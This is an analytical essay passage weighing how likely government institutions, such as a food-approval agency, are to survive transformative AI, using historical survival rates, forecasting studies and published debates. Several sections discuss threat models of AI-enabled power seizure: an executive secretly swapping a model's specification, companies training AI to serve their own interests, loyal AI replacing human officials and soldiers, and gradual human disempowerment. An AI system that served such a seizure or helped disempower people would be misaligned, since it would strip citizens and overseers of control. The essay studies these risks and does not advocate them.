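We can't tell from four cases which of these explanations is right. Any trait that Britain had and the other three lacked, such as a Protestant king, fits the pattern perfectly. A randomly chosen trait that only one of the four countries had would belong to the survivor a quarter of the time.

Sweden industrialised under a constitution that lasted 165 years, until 1974. Japan's new regime industrialised within a few decades and remained in place until it lost the Second World War. Imperial Germany also industrialised quickly and fell when it lost the First. These cases are some evidence against the idea that fast industrialisation alone brings down governments, and they make military defeat look more important. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) counts fourteen more French constitutions after the one of 1791, yet France still industrialised, which is a reason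 to doubt any simple rule.

Even defeat wasn't independent of industrialisation, though, since countries that industrialised late were more likely to lose. I'd put moderate weight on the lesson that other countries' machines endangered a government as much as its own did. The food agency's prospects may depend on whether its country leads in AI or adopts it under pressure from others.

### Forecasting borders and bombs 25 years ahead

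Planners could ask experts for forecasts instead of counting past cases. However, few long-range forecasts have been fairly tested, because most were too vague to score. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, adds that the figures needed to check a forecast may no longer be reliable or available decades later, even if a government agency publishes them today.

One of the few proper tests of long-range political forecasting began in 1988, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 forecasters which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he put similar questions to 34 forecasters and also asked which national borders would change, through secession, force or negotiation. The last forecast period ended in 2022. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023)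 compared the specialists' forecasts with those of well-educated people from other fields.

They scored each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. They also scored two simple rules. One always predicts no change, and the other assigns every country the actual average frequency of change over the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

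| Average error at 25 years (lower is better) | Specialists | Other forecasters | True average frequency | "No change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Border changes | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Forecasters beat both rules on both topics, even 25 years out. On nuclear weapons, specialists had half the error of the frequency rule. They gave an average probability of 72% to cases where a country went nuclear and 9% to cases where it didn't. On borders, expertise made no difference, and forecasters beat the frequency rule only slightly. When a border changed within 25 years, specialists had given it a 37% chance on average.

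The result is encouraging for forecasts that look decades ahead, but the test was fairly easy. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose topics where between 5% and 25% of cases change in 25 years, and they concede that critics can call these easy questions from a calm period of history. Kaufman's agencies, which ended at a rate of 0.3% a year, would have qualified. Lewis's post-war agencies would not, because at 3.8% a year, 62% of them would be gone in 25 years. The samples were also small, and forecasters spent only about a minute on each country.

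In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. No war came, so the specialists scored better, but Tetlock and colleagues calculated that they would have scored worse if one had broken out. Forecasters can earn a good record in calm times partly by dismissing upheavals that happen not to occur, so someone planning around AI who picks advisers by their record will tend to pick people who expect calm.

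In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, a commentary on the study, Poast argues that yes-or-no questions are the wrong test because good theories make conditional forecasts. His example is the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who predicted in 1990 that Europe would return to large-scale war, on the assumption that NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead. Poast concludes that the forecast was quite accurate, but that goes too far, because the forecast was never tested. A forecast such as "if AGI arrives, regulators will keep their power" also can't be tested until AGI arrives, and none of Tetlock's forecasters had to answer a question like it.

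### A century of change in ten years

Suppose the charity's planner accepts all these numbers and wants the chance that the food agency will still exist in 20 years. If the hazard rate is constant, that chance is (1 − the yearly rate) raised to the 20th power, which is 94% at Kaufman's rate of 0.3% and 46% at Lewis's rate of 3.8%. Both rates come from US federal agencies in the twentieth century, and the food agency could reasonably belong with either group.

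Any institution belongs to many groups with different survival rates, and no statistical rule picks the right group to use. This is called the reference-class problem. A planner can usually narrow the choice by asking about the institution's age, statute and political enemies. AI makes the problem worse because the planner also has to decide what counts as a year, since a calendar year may bring more change than it did in the past.

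Suppose AI packs a century of technological and economic change into ten years. If the risk to institutions depends on the amount of change rather than the passing of time, an agency would face a hundred years' worth of risk in that decade instead of ten.

| Hazard rate | Survives 20 ordinary years | Survives one decade with a century of change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% a year | 94% | 74% |
| 1% a year | 82% | 37% |
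| 3.8% a year | 46% | 2% |

In the middle row, the agency is less than half as likely to survive the compressed decade as twenty ordinary years, although the decade is half as long. If AGI arrives in year three of the approval campaign and the ruling comes in year eight, the planner would count three ordinary years plus five years that each hold ten years of change, for a total of 53 years of risk. The agency's chance of reaching year eight would then be 85% at Kaufman's rate and 13% at Lewis's, compared with 98% and 73% if all eight years were ordinary.

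Calendar time is the right measure if institutions mostly end through events that happen at a human pace. Lewis's results partly support this. An agency was about 67% more likely to be terminated in a given year if the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when it was created, and American presidential elections come every four years however fast AI laboratories work. Abolishing an agency by statute also takes hearings, votes and a signature. Calendar time would apply only if AI left the frequency of elections, wars and coups roughly unchanged.

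Counting change instead makes sense if institutions fall because wealth and military strength move to people whom the old rules leave out, as in nineteenth-century Britain, or to foreign powers, as in East Asia. But the historical rate behind the 37% in the table comes from a world in which governments had a year to adjust to each year's change. Applying that rate to a compressed decade also assumes that they can now adjust ten times as fast.

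Britain took 86 years to get from the first Reform Act to votes for nearly all men. At ten times the speed, Parliament would have had less than nine years to pass the same laws, with roughly two general elections to debate them. If AI speeds up the economy but legislators, judges and voters still take as long to decide, the chance of survival would be lower than 37%. Elkins and colleagues similarly argue that a rigid constitution may suit a society where technology changes slowly but perform poorly where it changes fast.

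The risk could easily depend on both calendar time and the amount of change. If half of a 1% yearly risk follows the calendar and half follows the amount of change, the compressed decade carries as much risk as 55 ordinary years (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100), and the agency has a 58% chance of surviving it. The share that follows change is a guess, and none of the historical studies estimates it. Trying several values could still help a planner, because a project that looks good only when the share is near zero depends on AI having little effect on how institutions end.

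## Why might today's institutions survive transformative AI?

Historical survival rates don't show how much risk AI adds, so a planner also needs to consider what might keep institutions in place. People have suggested that AI will spread slowly, that governments will restrain it, that laws and voters will resist change, that AI systems will uphold the existing order, and that democracy and markets will remain the best arrangements available. Some of these reasons rest on opposite assumptions about AI, and several are much better reasons to expect an institution to keep its form than to expect it to keep its power.

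### Slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that we should treat it like electricity and other powerful general-purpose technologies. They expect AI to matter on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so their view allows for transformative AI, but only if it arrives over decades.

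Their argument starts from the premise that AI changes society when people use it, and that a new model in a laboratory changes very little. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the transcript of a July keynote, Narayanan describes four stages of this process. Researchers improve a method, companies build products from it, individuals start using them, and finally organisations and laws change to suit them. He thinks the last stage takes decades and has barely begun for AI. Similarly, factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little at first. It took about 40 years to rearrange factories around the assembly line, which also required new labour laws and new ways of training and hiring workers.

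The second premise is that AI adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) slow adoption further.

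The third premise is that better AI can't remove these bottlenecks, because they lie outside the AI. Even an AI that had designed its own successor would need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years to test a new medical treatment. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

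If all three premises hold, legislatures and agencies have decades to adjust, and the charity's food agency will very probably still be ruling on new foods in year eight. Institutions would still change, however, since the final stage includes changes to the law.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander, a blogger and psychiatrist who co-wrote the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis predictor, but in one survey 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a different survey, in which the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023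 to 12% in 2024. The surveys asked different questions, so both could be right.

Alexander's more important point is about AI use by laboratories, governments and armed forces. An AI laboratory can use a new model for AI research as soon as it exists, without a regulator's approval. If that research leads to superintelligence, the laboratory could use it to persuade officials to reduce bureaucracy elsewhere.

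The two sides are partly talking about different things. The average speed of adoption determines when most workplaces change. But a government can lose its power to a single company or army that adopts AI early, even if hospitals adopt it slowly. Slow average adoption is therefore better evidence that daily life will stay familiar for a while than that parliaments will stay in charge.

The argument also relies on institutions to protect themselves. Regulators help slow AI down, and that slower pace is supposed to let regulators survive. The two could sustain each other for decades, so the reasoning isn't a fallacy. But if someone finds a way around the regulators, AI will speed up just when regulators need time to respond.

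Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge some of this in their guide, where they call the thesis "as much a prescription as a prediction." They concede that it is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. By July 2026, Narayanan was describing the framework as correct "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs, though he still doubted that self-improvement in a laboratory would quickly put everyone out of work.

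Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander replied that there is no particular reason evolution would have brought human forecasting to its limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends more on tools and training than on biology, so better AI can also improve the people it competes against.

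AI's ability to persuade matters more here than its ability to forecast, because many of the bottlenecks involve getting people to agree. If AI became much better than people at changing minds, it could overcome some of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to slow it down.

### Political restraint

Some animal advocates expect governments to restrain AI much as they restrained nuclear power. After about 70 years, the world has roughly 440 reactors, which produce about 9% of its electricity. Countries could afford the few thousand needed to produce all of it, but a handful of accidents made people afraid of nuclear power, and Germany shut its last reactors in 2023. Meanwhile, air pollution from fossil fuels kills millions of people a year.

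On this view, AI will also have frightening accidents. A plane might crash while an AI assistant flies it and the pilot sleeps, or an autonomous truck might hit a school. Voters will then demand strict limits, even if AI does far more good than harm, and governments will impose them and keep them for decades. AI will stay useful without remaking society, so people will still have to persuade food agencies to approve cultivated meat, for example.

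This argument is mostly about whether transformative AI arrives at all, and only indirectly about whether institutions would survive it. A planner who has already moved their forecast of AGI from year three to year ten because governments may restrain it shouldn't count the same restraint again as a reason to expect the food agency to survive AGI.

Nuclear power was also unusually easy to give up, because coal and gas plants could supply the same electricity. A country that gave up advanced AI might have no substitute. Reactors take years to build and can't be copied, whereas anyone with a model's files and enough chips can run another copy. But training the most advanced models requires enormous data centres, which inspectors could find about as easily as reactors.

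Nuclear weapons are a worse precedent for restraint than nuclear power. The public's growing fear of accidents held back power stations, but governments feared their rivals and had built about 70,000 warheads by the mid-1980s, most of them American or Soviet. If governments come to see AI as a source of military strength, they may restrict chatbots and self-driving trucks while racing to build the systems most likely to threaten existing institutions.

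Restraint on nuclear power also varied by country, and France still gets about two thirds of its electricity from reactors. With AI, a single powerful country that refuses to slow down could change the situation for everyone else, as the industrial powers did for Japan and China in the nineteenth century. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, writes that slowing AI down would probably be good if the world could do it elegantly, but that without a coordinated global slowdown, AI development is happening at breakneck speed. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to slow down.

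Even temporary restraint could help the charity. A six-year delay would move AGI from year three to year nine, so the agency would rule before AGI arrived. Most of the sales that follow the ruling would still happen after AGI, so the delay would do more to protect the ruling than to protect its benefits.

### Human signatures and familiar voters

Many laws reserve decisions for people. The EU's data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to avoid legally significant decisions that a machine makes alone. A US appeals court ruled in 2022 that only a human can be the inventor on a patent. The law also assumes that judges, ministers and agency heads will be people. These rules would remain in force after AGI arrives unless a legislature repealed them, and legislators may not want to remove themselves or their voters from government.

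If we ignore immigration, nearly nine in ten of the Americans who will be old enough to vote eight years from now are already adults, since about 4 million turn 18 each year in a country with more than 260 million adults. A US senator elected two years from now can serve six years before facing another election, and federal judges can serve for life. If AGI arrives three years from now, people who formed their habits and loyalties before it will govern for years afterwards.

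This is the best reason to think that part of the risk to institutions depends on how much time passes rather than how much technology changes. McKay relied on a similar idea when she suggested that society might insist on human decision-makers for longer than her critic expected.

However, the same people can accept very different arrangements when circumstances change. In 2020, voters and officials with decades of settled habits accepted closed schools and borders within weeks. That December, the FDA authorised a COVID-19 vaccine less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome, using emergency powers that Congress had already given it. The agency adapted by working much faster than usual while keeping its power, so it is risky to assume in a long-term plan that approvals will always take eight years.

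Germany in 1933 is a more worrying example. In March, the Reichstag gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws without it. The new regime dismissed Jewish officials and political opponents, but most judges and civil servants stayed in their jobs, and the regime never formally repealed the old constitution. Someone who looked only at the laws and the staff would have missed most of what had happened.

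A rule that a human must sign each decision has the same weakness, because the signature can become a formality. Legal and personal stickiness is therefore strong evidence that the food agency will still have its name, offices and much of its staff in year eight. The evidence that the agency will still make real decisions is weaker, especially over the decades in which the charity hopes to see cultivated meat on sale.

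### Continuity through AI itself

The next argument assumes that AI will advance very fast. *On Owning Galaxies*, a forum post, mocks the idea that shares in AI companies will someday buy galaxies. It argues that property rights depend on power, and that superintelligent AI would hold that power. In the comments, Alexander argues that continuity between the old order and the new one is one of many possible futures.

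AI companies now train their models to follow a specification in the spirit the company intended. Alexander agrees that this doesn't work perfectly yet, but he thinks that if humanity survives superintelligence, the reason may be that this kind of training came to work reliably. He guesses that specifications will still require models to serve users well, obey national law and defer to a corporate board, which will eventually include the government.

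Alexander expects little time between AI that resembles a good remote worker and superintelligence, so nobody will have much chance to replace the specification with something radically different. He expects policymakers to ask obedient superintelligences how to get through the transition safely, receive excellent advice and follow it. He thinks the new form of government will grow out of the old one, partly because people with power like the present order and partly because revolutions are hard to organise.

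Alexander thinks institutions might last because AI moves too quickly for anyone to replace them, while Narayanan and Kapoor think they will last because AI moves slowly. These explanations can't both hold in the same future, but a planner can give some weight to each by counting slow diffusion as a reason for survival only in futures where AI moves slowly, and obedient AI only in futures where it moves quickly.

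A shortage of time doesn't always prevent revolutions. Russia had two in 1917, during a war. A shortage of time also affects legislatures more than small groups, because Parliament needs months to pass a law about AI, while a few executives can change a company's plans in an afternoon.

The main objection in the comments is about who controls the specification. One commenter noted that Stalin took over the Soviet Union largely by appointing loyal people to important posts, and asked who would design the board that the AI is supposed to obey. Alexander replied that a chief executive who wanted a personally loyal AI would have to replace the alignment team, the staff who train models to behave as intended, with people who were obedient and extremely capable. The new team would have to retrain every important model without anyone noticing, while staying ahead of every other company and country.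 He compared this to a hospital chief executive trying to get the staff to poison the 1% of patients he disliked. He also pointed out that OpenAI's earlier alignment teams had criticised its chief executive, quit and founded competitors.

Those obstacles are serious for a lone conspirator but less serious for someone who moves gradually. Another commenter imagined an executive who defines the specification as whatever document carries the company's latest digital signature, keeps a copy of the signing key, and swaps the document at the last moment. Each step before the swap would look harmless. A third commenter asked whether the company as a whole might train AI to serve its own interests and publish a misleading specification. In that case, many of the people Alexander relies on to object would benefit from staying quiet.

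*On Owning Galaxies* also objects that OpenAI's specification was designed for chatbots, and that training a model on a document doesn't make the model want to follow it. OpenAI has revised the specification several times since first publishing it in 2024, which shows how easily a company can change rules that, according to Alexander, might one day preserve the political order.

Even if Alexander is right, today's institutions might survive mostly in form. He recommends the ending of *AI 2027* in which development slows and an Oversight Committee of government and business leaders controls the AI. A commenter thought this committee looked like a new ruling class. Alexander replied that no chief executive could manage alone, and that a group drawn from the existing system might keep money for the same reasons the system keeps it now. That could well be true, but a parliament that needed the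 committee's permission to act would have lost its power, even if the committee's members used to sit in it.

Alexander's earlier argument doesn't depend on a specification. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025), he suggested that many companies and smaller groups might hold powerful AI, leaving no coalition strong enough to overthrow the government, or that the government might control so much AI itself that nobody could overthrow it. In either case, he wrote, "normal democratic rules would still apply". The first possibility is more reassuring for a regulator, because a government too strong for anyone to overthrow may also be too strong for voters or courts to restrain.

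Law-following AI would tie AI systems to the law rather than to a company's document. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, should refuse illegal orders from the people they work for. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which would break the law if their bosses wanted them to. Older proposals for law-abiding machines involved translating statutes into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language.

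This would help the food agency directly. If AI agents ran the country's supermarkets and refused to stock unapproved food, the agency's rulings would still determine what people could buy, perhaps more reliably than they do now. If the legislature changed the law, the agents would change their behaviour. But O'Keefe and colleagues are recommending a design, which governments may not require and developers may not get to work. Agents that follow the law would also protect whoever writes it, so if a ruler took over the legislature by legal means, they would enforce the ruler's statutes.

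A dispute in early 2026 shows that it can be hard to say what counts as preserving the existing order. According to Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon had signed a contract requiring it to follow Anthropic's usage policy, but in January it asked to drop the policy and use the company's AI for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic asked for a guarantee that the Pentagon wouldn't use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without a human decision, and the Pentagon refused. They disagreed over whether the company's rules should forbid things that the law might allow. An AI that obeyed only the law would have settled the dispute in the Pentagon's favour, while one that also obeyed Anthropic's policy would have given a private company a veto over a government department.

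AI systems might also have their own reasons to preserve institutions. In episode 48 of the AI safety podcast *AXRP* (2026), Guive Assadi argues that AIs with property rights would come to rely on the property system and so would avoid undermining it.

### Are markets and democracy still the best arrangements?

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), philosopher Simon Goldstein and law professor Peter Salib make the most thorough case for keeping today's kind of institutions. They use "liberalism" to mean market economies under democratic government, with rights that set the rules for both. They argue that it is the best system for governing the far future, including a future with transformative AI and settlements across space.

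They take the standard arguments for markets and democracy, identify the conditions each depends on, and ask whether those conditions will still hold. They conclude that most will.

| Argument | How it works | Goldstein and Salib's view of the far future |
|---|---|---|
| Markets gather information | Prices and purchases reveal what people know and want | Mostly holds, since people reveal some knowledge only by making choices |
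| Markets allocate goods | People trade until nobody can gain without someone else losing | Probably stronger, because AI makes deals cheaper to arrange and check |
| Markets encourage innovation | Firms profit from new ideas and lose out if they stagnate | Holds unless new ideas run out |
| Voters pool knowledge | A large group can judge better than its average member | Weaker, because individual predictions may become very accurate |
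| Elections reward public goods | A leader with many supporters can't afford to pay each one | Holds |
| Votes make promises credible | The rich can't easily stop sharing once the threat of revolt has passed | Uncertain, but perhaps more valuable |
| Elections correct mistakes | Voters can remove bad leaders peacefully | Stronger, because mistakes could otherwise last longer |
| Democracy allows compromise | Groups with different values share decisions | Probably stronger, because values may differ more |

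The argument about public goods comes from selectorate theory, which explains a leader's choices by how many supporters the leader needs. Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend. If 1,000 generals and officials keep the leader in office, each can get $1 million. If the leader needs 5 million voters, each can get only $200. A flood defence that costs $1 billion and is worth $300 to each voter would then win more support than the cash.

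This reasoning should still apply after AGI if leaders still need millions of human supporters, but they might not. According to Forethought's summary of an interview with Goldstein and Salib, they think AGI could make autocracy more competitive because loyal AI officials and soldiers could replace the human coalition that a ruler needs now.

Goldstein and Salib think that people who expect AI to cause a political crisis are repeating Karl Marx's mistake. Marx correctly saw that industrialisation pushed down wages and concentrated wealth, and predicted that capitalism would collapse. He didn't foresee that voters would create welfare states, or that a coal miner's descendants might operate ultrasound machines. In Goldstein and Salib's view, forecasters of AI disasters likewise project one harmful trend forward and overlook that institutions will respond in ways nobody can describe in advance.

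Goldstein and Salib's argument from Marx's failed prediction is a good warning against assuming that institutions will stay the same as the world changes. As a forecast, it relies heavily on the countries where things went well. Britain avoided revolution, but Russia and China had revolutions in Marx's name. The response that proved Marx wrong also involved changing institutions as well as using them. The British Parliament survived by changing who could vote, a process that took almost a century. Goldstein and Salib say that early industrial countries were liberal, but in 1830 Britain was far from being a democracy as they define it.

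They accept that the same may be true of AI, and write that liberal institutions will need updating, "perhaps radically". Their main example is voting. If every AI had a vote, anyone who could afford enough computing power could create large numbers of voters. They suggest excluding AIs that merely do what a particular person wants, capping the AIs' total share of the vote, or limiting how fast AIs can reproduce. Constitutions would have to protect many of these rules from ordinary majorities. In markets, AIs with their own goals might need legal rights and duties, along with ways to tell one AI from another and punish those that break the law.

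A country could make all of these changes, abolish its food agency, and still be liberal in Goldstein and Salib's sense. The charity needs that agency to keep its power, or a lawful successor to honour its rulings, and the survival of markets and elections doesn't guarantee either.

An institution may be the best available and still not last. The Dutch Republic was among the richest and most tolerant countries in seventeenth-century Europe, but it fell to French troops and Dutch revolutionaries in 1795. Good institutions do have some advantages in survival, because they can make a country rich enough to defend itself and people may fight to keep them. But those advantages depend on what wins wars and whose support rulers need, and AI could change both.

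One of Goldstein and Salib's own examples shows why the difference matters. They imagine a small, well-meaning group that seizes power, with a 20% chance of creating a society worth half as much as the best possible one. The alternative is a liberal path that leads with certainty to a society worth 45% as much. If failure is worth nothing, the expected values are:

Seizing power: 0.2 × 50% = 10%

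The liberal path: 1 × 45% = 45%

The liberal path comes out far ahead only because the example gives it a 100% chance of success. If liberal institutions had a 20% chance of lasting long enough to produce the good society, their expected value would be 0.2 × 45% = 9%, slightly worse than the coup. The two options have equal expected value when that chance is about 22%. So even comparing which institutions are best requires forecasting how long they will last. This is not an argument for coups, since a failed coup could have a value far below zero.

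Goldstein and Salib doubt that one organisation could come to dominate a liberal democracy, because elections and separate branches of government exist to prevent that. They also think voters who lose their jobs to AI will demand redistribution and get it. Both claims depend on elections and courts still constraining the people with the most powerful AI, which pessimists doubt.

### What regulators did in 2025 and 2026

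If institutions must adapt to survive, their recent behaviour gives some evidence of whether they can. In May 2025 the FDA announced that it had finished its first trial of AI-assisted scientific review, and in June it gave all its staff an AI tool called Elsa. One official said that AI had cut some review tasks from three days to minutes. In July, CNN reported that some employees had found Elsa citing studies that didn't exist.

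The FDA helps regulate cultivated meat, so this example is close to the charity's case. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the agency as a brake on AI in medicine, yet it adopted generative AI for its own work within three years of ChatGPT's release. This is some evidence against slow diffusion and for adaptation. The example also shows why faster paperwork may not make approvals much faster, since reviewers lose some of the time saved if they have to check whether a study exists. The FDA kept the legal power to approve products, but the announcements don't show how often reviewers disagree with the AI or what happens when they do.

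The EU's record is more mixed. Its legislators adapted the AI Act to a technology they hadn't expected, but kept a definition that didn't quite fit. The European Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, was aimed at AI systems with a specific purpose, such as sorting job applications. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that legislators added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Those rules rely on the definition of a "serious incident", which legislators had written with the narrower systems in mind and didn't adapt.

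Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher ("The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...", The Next Web, August 2026). This is a clear case of an existing institution gaining legal authority over advanced AI. The Commission's power in practice depends on whether companies change their models when it tells them to.

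A few days before those powers took effect, the EU postponed another part of the law, the duties on high-risk AI systems. Most of these would have applied from August 2026, but the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026). The Commission had argued that companies needed technical standards that weren't ready, while critics saw the delay as a concession to industry. Both explanations could be true. A legislature that corrects an unrealistic deadline is adapting, but one that gives way whenever companies object is losing power, even if its laws are never repealed. The postponed duties include designing high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, one of the legal protections for human decision-makers that the argument from stickiness relies on.

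The dates also suggest how fast the EU can move. It took three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release to gain enforceable powers over the companies that make such models, and it already had a draft law to build on. If AGI arrives in year three and the response takes equally long, new powers will begin between years six and seven, before the food agency decides on cultivated meat. That might be soon enough if superintelligence is still a decade away. If superintelligence follows AGI by six months, the Commission will wait more than three years for new powers over systems far more capable than its staff.

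## What could weaken or replace today's governments?

New powers will do a regulator little good if its government is losing power. A government could lose power gradually, as AI takes over work it has needed its citizens to do. It could also lose power suddenly, if one AI project becomes stronger than every government or a few people use AI to seize the state. The food agency would probably keep its name and offices if the loss were gradual, but it might not survive a sudden one.

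### Workers, taxpayers and soldiers

Garfinkel (2021) points out in *Is democracy a fad?* that states have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the past two centuries. Some cities in ancient Greece came close to modern democracy, but that trend ended after a couple of hundred years. Democracy's recent success is therefore weak evidence that it will last. Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, also has a more specific worry, based on a theory about why democracy spread.

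In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, elites accept democracy when they would lose less by accepting it than by refusing. Before industrialisation, most wealth was land, which a popular government could divide among farmers, so landowners had a lot to lose. A car factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Factory owners also gain from public schools, because they need educated workers. Refusing democracy also became more dangerous, because workers in cities could gather in large crowds, a strike in one industry could halt others, and mass armies gave ordinary men weapons.

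One argument is that AI could give rulers less reason to provide things such as schools, courts and votes. Rulers had to offer these in return because states needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, and people could refuse. If AI does the work, AI companies pay the taxes and machines guard the government, refusing would do rulers very little harm.

Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from people's work and spending. A general strike that halves this $80 billion costs the government $40 billion a year, so spending $30 billion a year on the schools the strikers want would be cheaper. If AI instead did most of the work, and people accounted for only $5 billion of the same total, a strike that halved their share would cost $2.5 billion a year, and a government that cares only about money would refuse to pay for the schools.

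But AI could also make the country ten times as rich. The government would then collect $1 trillion, and the same schools would take up 3% of its revenue instead of 30%. It would need much less goodwill to provide them, though people would have less power to demand them. Garfinkel acknowledges that elites who are already extremely wealthy may not mind sharing.

Being needed has never been enough to give people power. American cotton planters depended on enslaved workers, and the Soviet Union needed its workers and soldiers as much as any democracy did. People gain from being needed only when they can refuse together to work or fight without being crushed. The bargaining argument is therefore best read as being about one support for popular government. AI might remove that support while others remain.

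Garfinkel first gave an 80% chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies in a thousand years, assuming that people still exist and mostly govern themselves. He later lowered it to 65% and called the number mostly made up. A commenter argued that established democracies are hard to dislodge, but Garfinkel doubted that this would protect them for centuries once the conditions that produced them had gone. The animal charity needs institutions to last only for decades, and a democracy might last that long even if those conditions were slowly disappearing.

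### Three views of who gains the power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from democracy to society as a whole. People influence governments and markets deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because these institutions need them, since even a totalitarian state needs human police officers. Kulveit and colleagues think that the second kind matters more and that we overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

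People could lose this influence without anyone plotting against humanity. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that lets AI decide. A country that keeps human generals and regulators worries about falling behind one that doesn't. People as a group can lose control even if each decision to hand over a task is sensible and each AI system does exactly what its users ask.

The result might look like good government. Kulveit and colleagues imagine less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Elections continue and politicians make the official decisions, but the politicians rely on AI to recommend laws, write them and explain existing law. Eventually the law may become too complicated for anyone to use without AI. The food agency in such a country would keep its form, and its director might believe the agency was still in charge.

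Kulveit and colleagues also explain why taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income could backfire. The payments would protect living standards if people lost their wages, but people would then rely on a government that no longer needed them. They would depend more on the political system just as it was becoming less reliable.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, focus on the people who control AI. They compare AGI to oil, because both can produce a large income for a few owners who need few workers. They expect large firms to stop hiring junior office staff first, then to replace employees from the bottom up, until some boards replace even the chief executive. Governments would collect more from AI companies and less from workers, and would get no financial return from educating people nobody will hire.

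| Account | What ordinary people lose | Who gains power | When it might happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel | Their means of pressing elites to accept elections | Political and economic elites | Over centuries |
| Drago and Laine | Governments' and companies' reasons to invest in them | States and companies that control AI | Once AI can replace most workers |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Influence over the economy, culture and the state | AI systems, and possibly no human at all | Step by step, without any sudden jump in AI |

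These accounts lead to different plans. If Drago and Laine are right, someone still decides what shops may sell, and the charity should work out whether it is a minister, the head of an AI company or someone else. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the minister may be as powerless as the food agency, because any country that overrules its AI systems loses trade or security. Lobbying the minister would then achieve little.

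Which of them is closer depends on whether leaders can control large numbers of AI systems, and on how much ground they would lose to competitors by trying. A president with perfectly obedient AI and no serious rivals would not lose any power. Competition between governments is also weaker in some areas than in others. A country that lets humans take an extra year to approve cultivated meat loses some business, but doesn't become more vulnerable to invasion. Humans might therefore keep control of food regulation for longer than defence.

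### Oman, Equatorial Guinea and Norway

Oil-rich countries are the closest real test of whether governments neglect people they don't need to tax. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from a natural resource. Both *Gradual Disempowerment* and *The Intelligence Curse* rely on the comparison with rentier states.

Drago and Laine quote a study by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each was then ruled by a single autocrat for decades. Between 1995 and 2014, each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person per year from natural resources. In Oman, the death rate among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor while the president's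 circle took the oil money.

The contrast between Oman and Equatorial Guinea counts against a simple oil analogy. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI by the amount of text it processes, lists Oman and Saudi Arabia among oil states whose citizens mostly live in abject poverty, but Oman's record contradicts this. Neither Oman nor Equatorial Guinea gave its people much political power, however, so Oman is an example of a government that looked after its people without being accountable to them.

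Eibl and Hertog think rulers in countries like Oman spent money on the public because they feared revolt. Cheap surveillance and armed drones could make rulers much less afraid of revolt, which makes Oman a less comforting precedent for AI. Drago and Laine add that a ruler who buys off the public under threat can stop paying when the threat passes.

Norway is the best counterexample. It has put its oil money into a fund worth over $300,000 per citizen, and it remains one of the world's most democratic countries. Drago and Laine attribute this to institutions that Norway had before it found oil: a stable democracy, capable officials, little corruption, working courts and a critical press. They also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but that fairly strong democracies did not.

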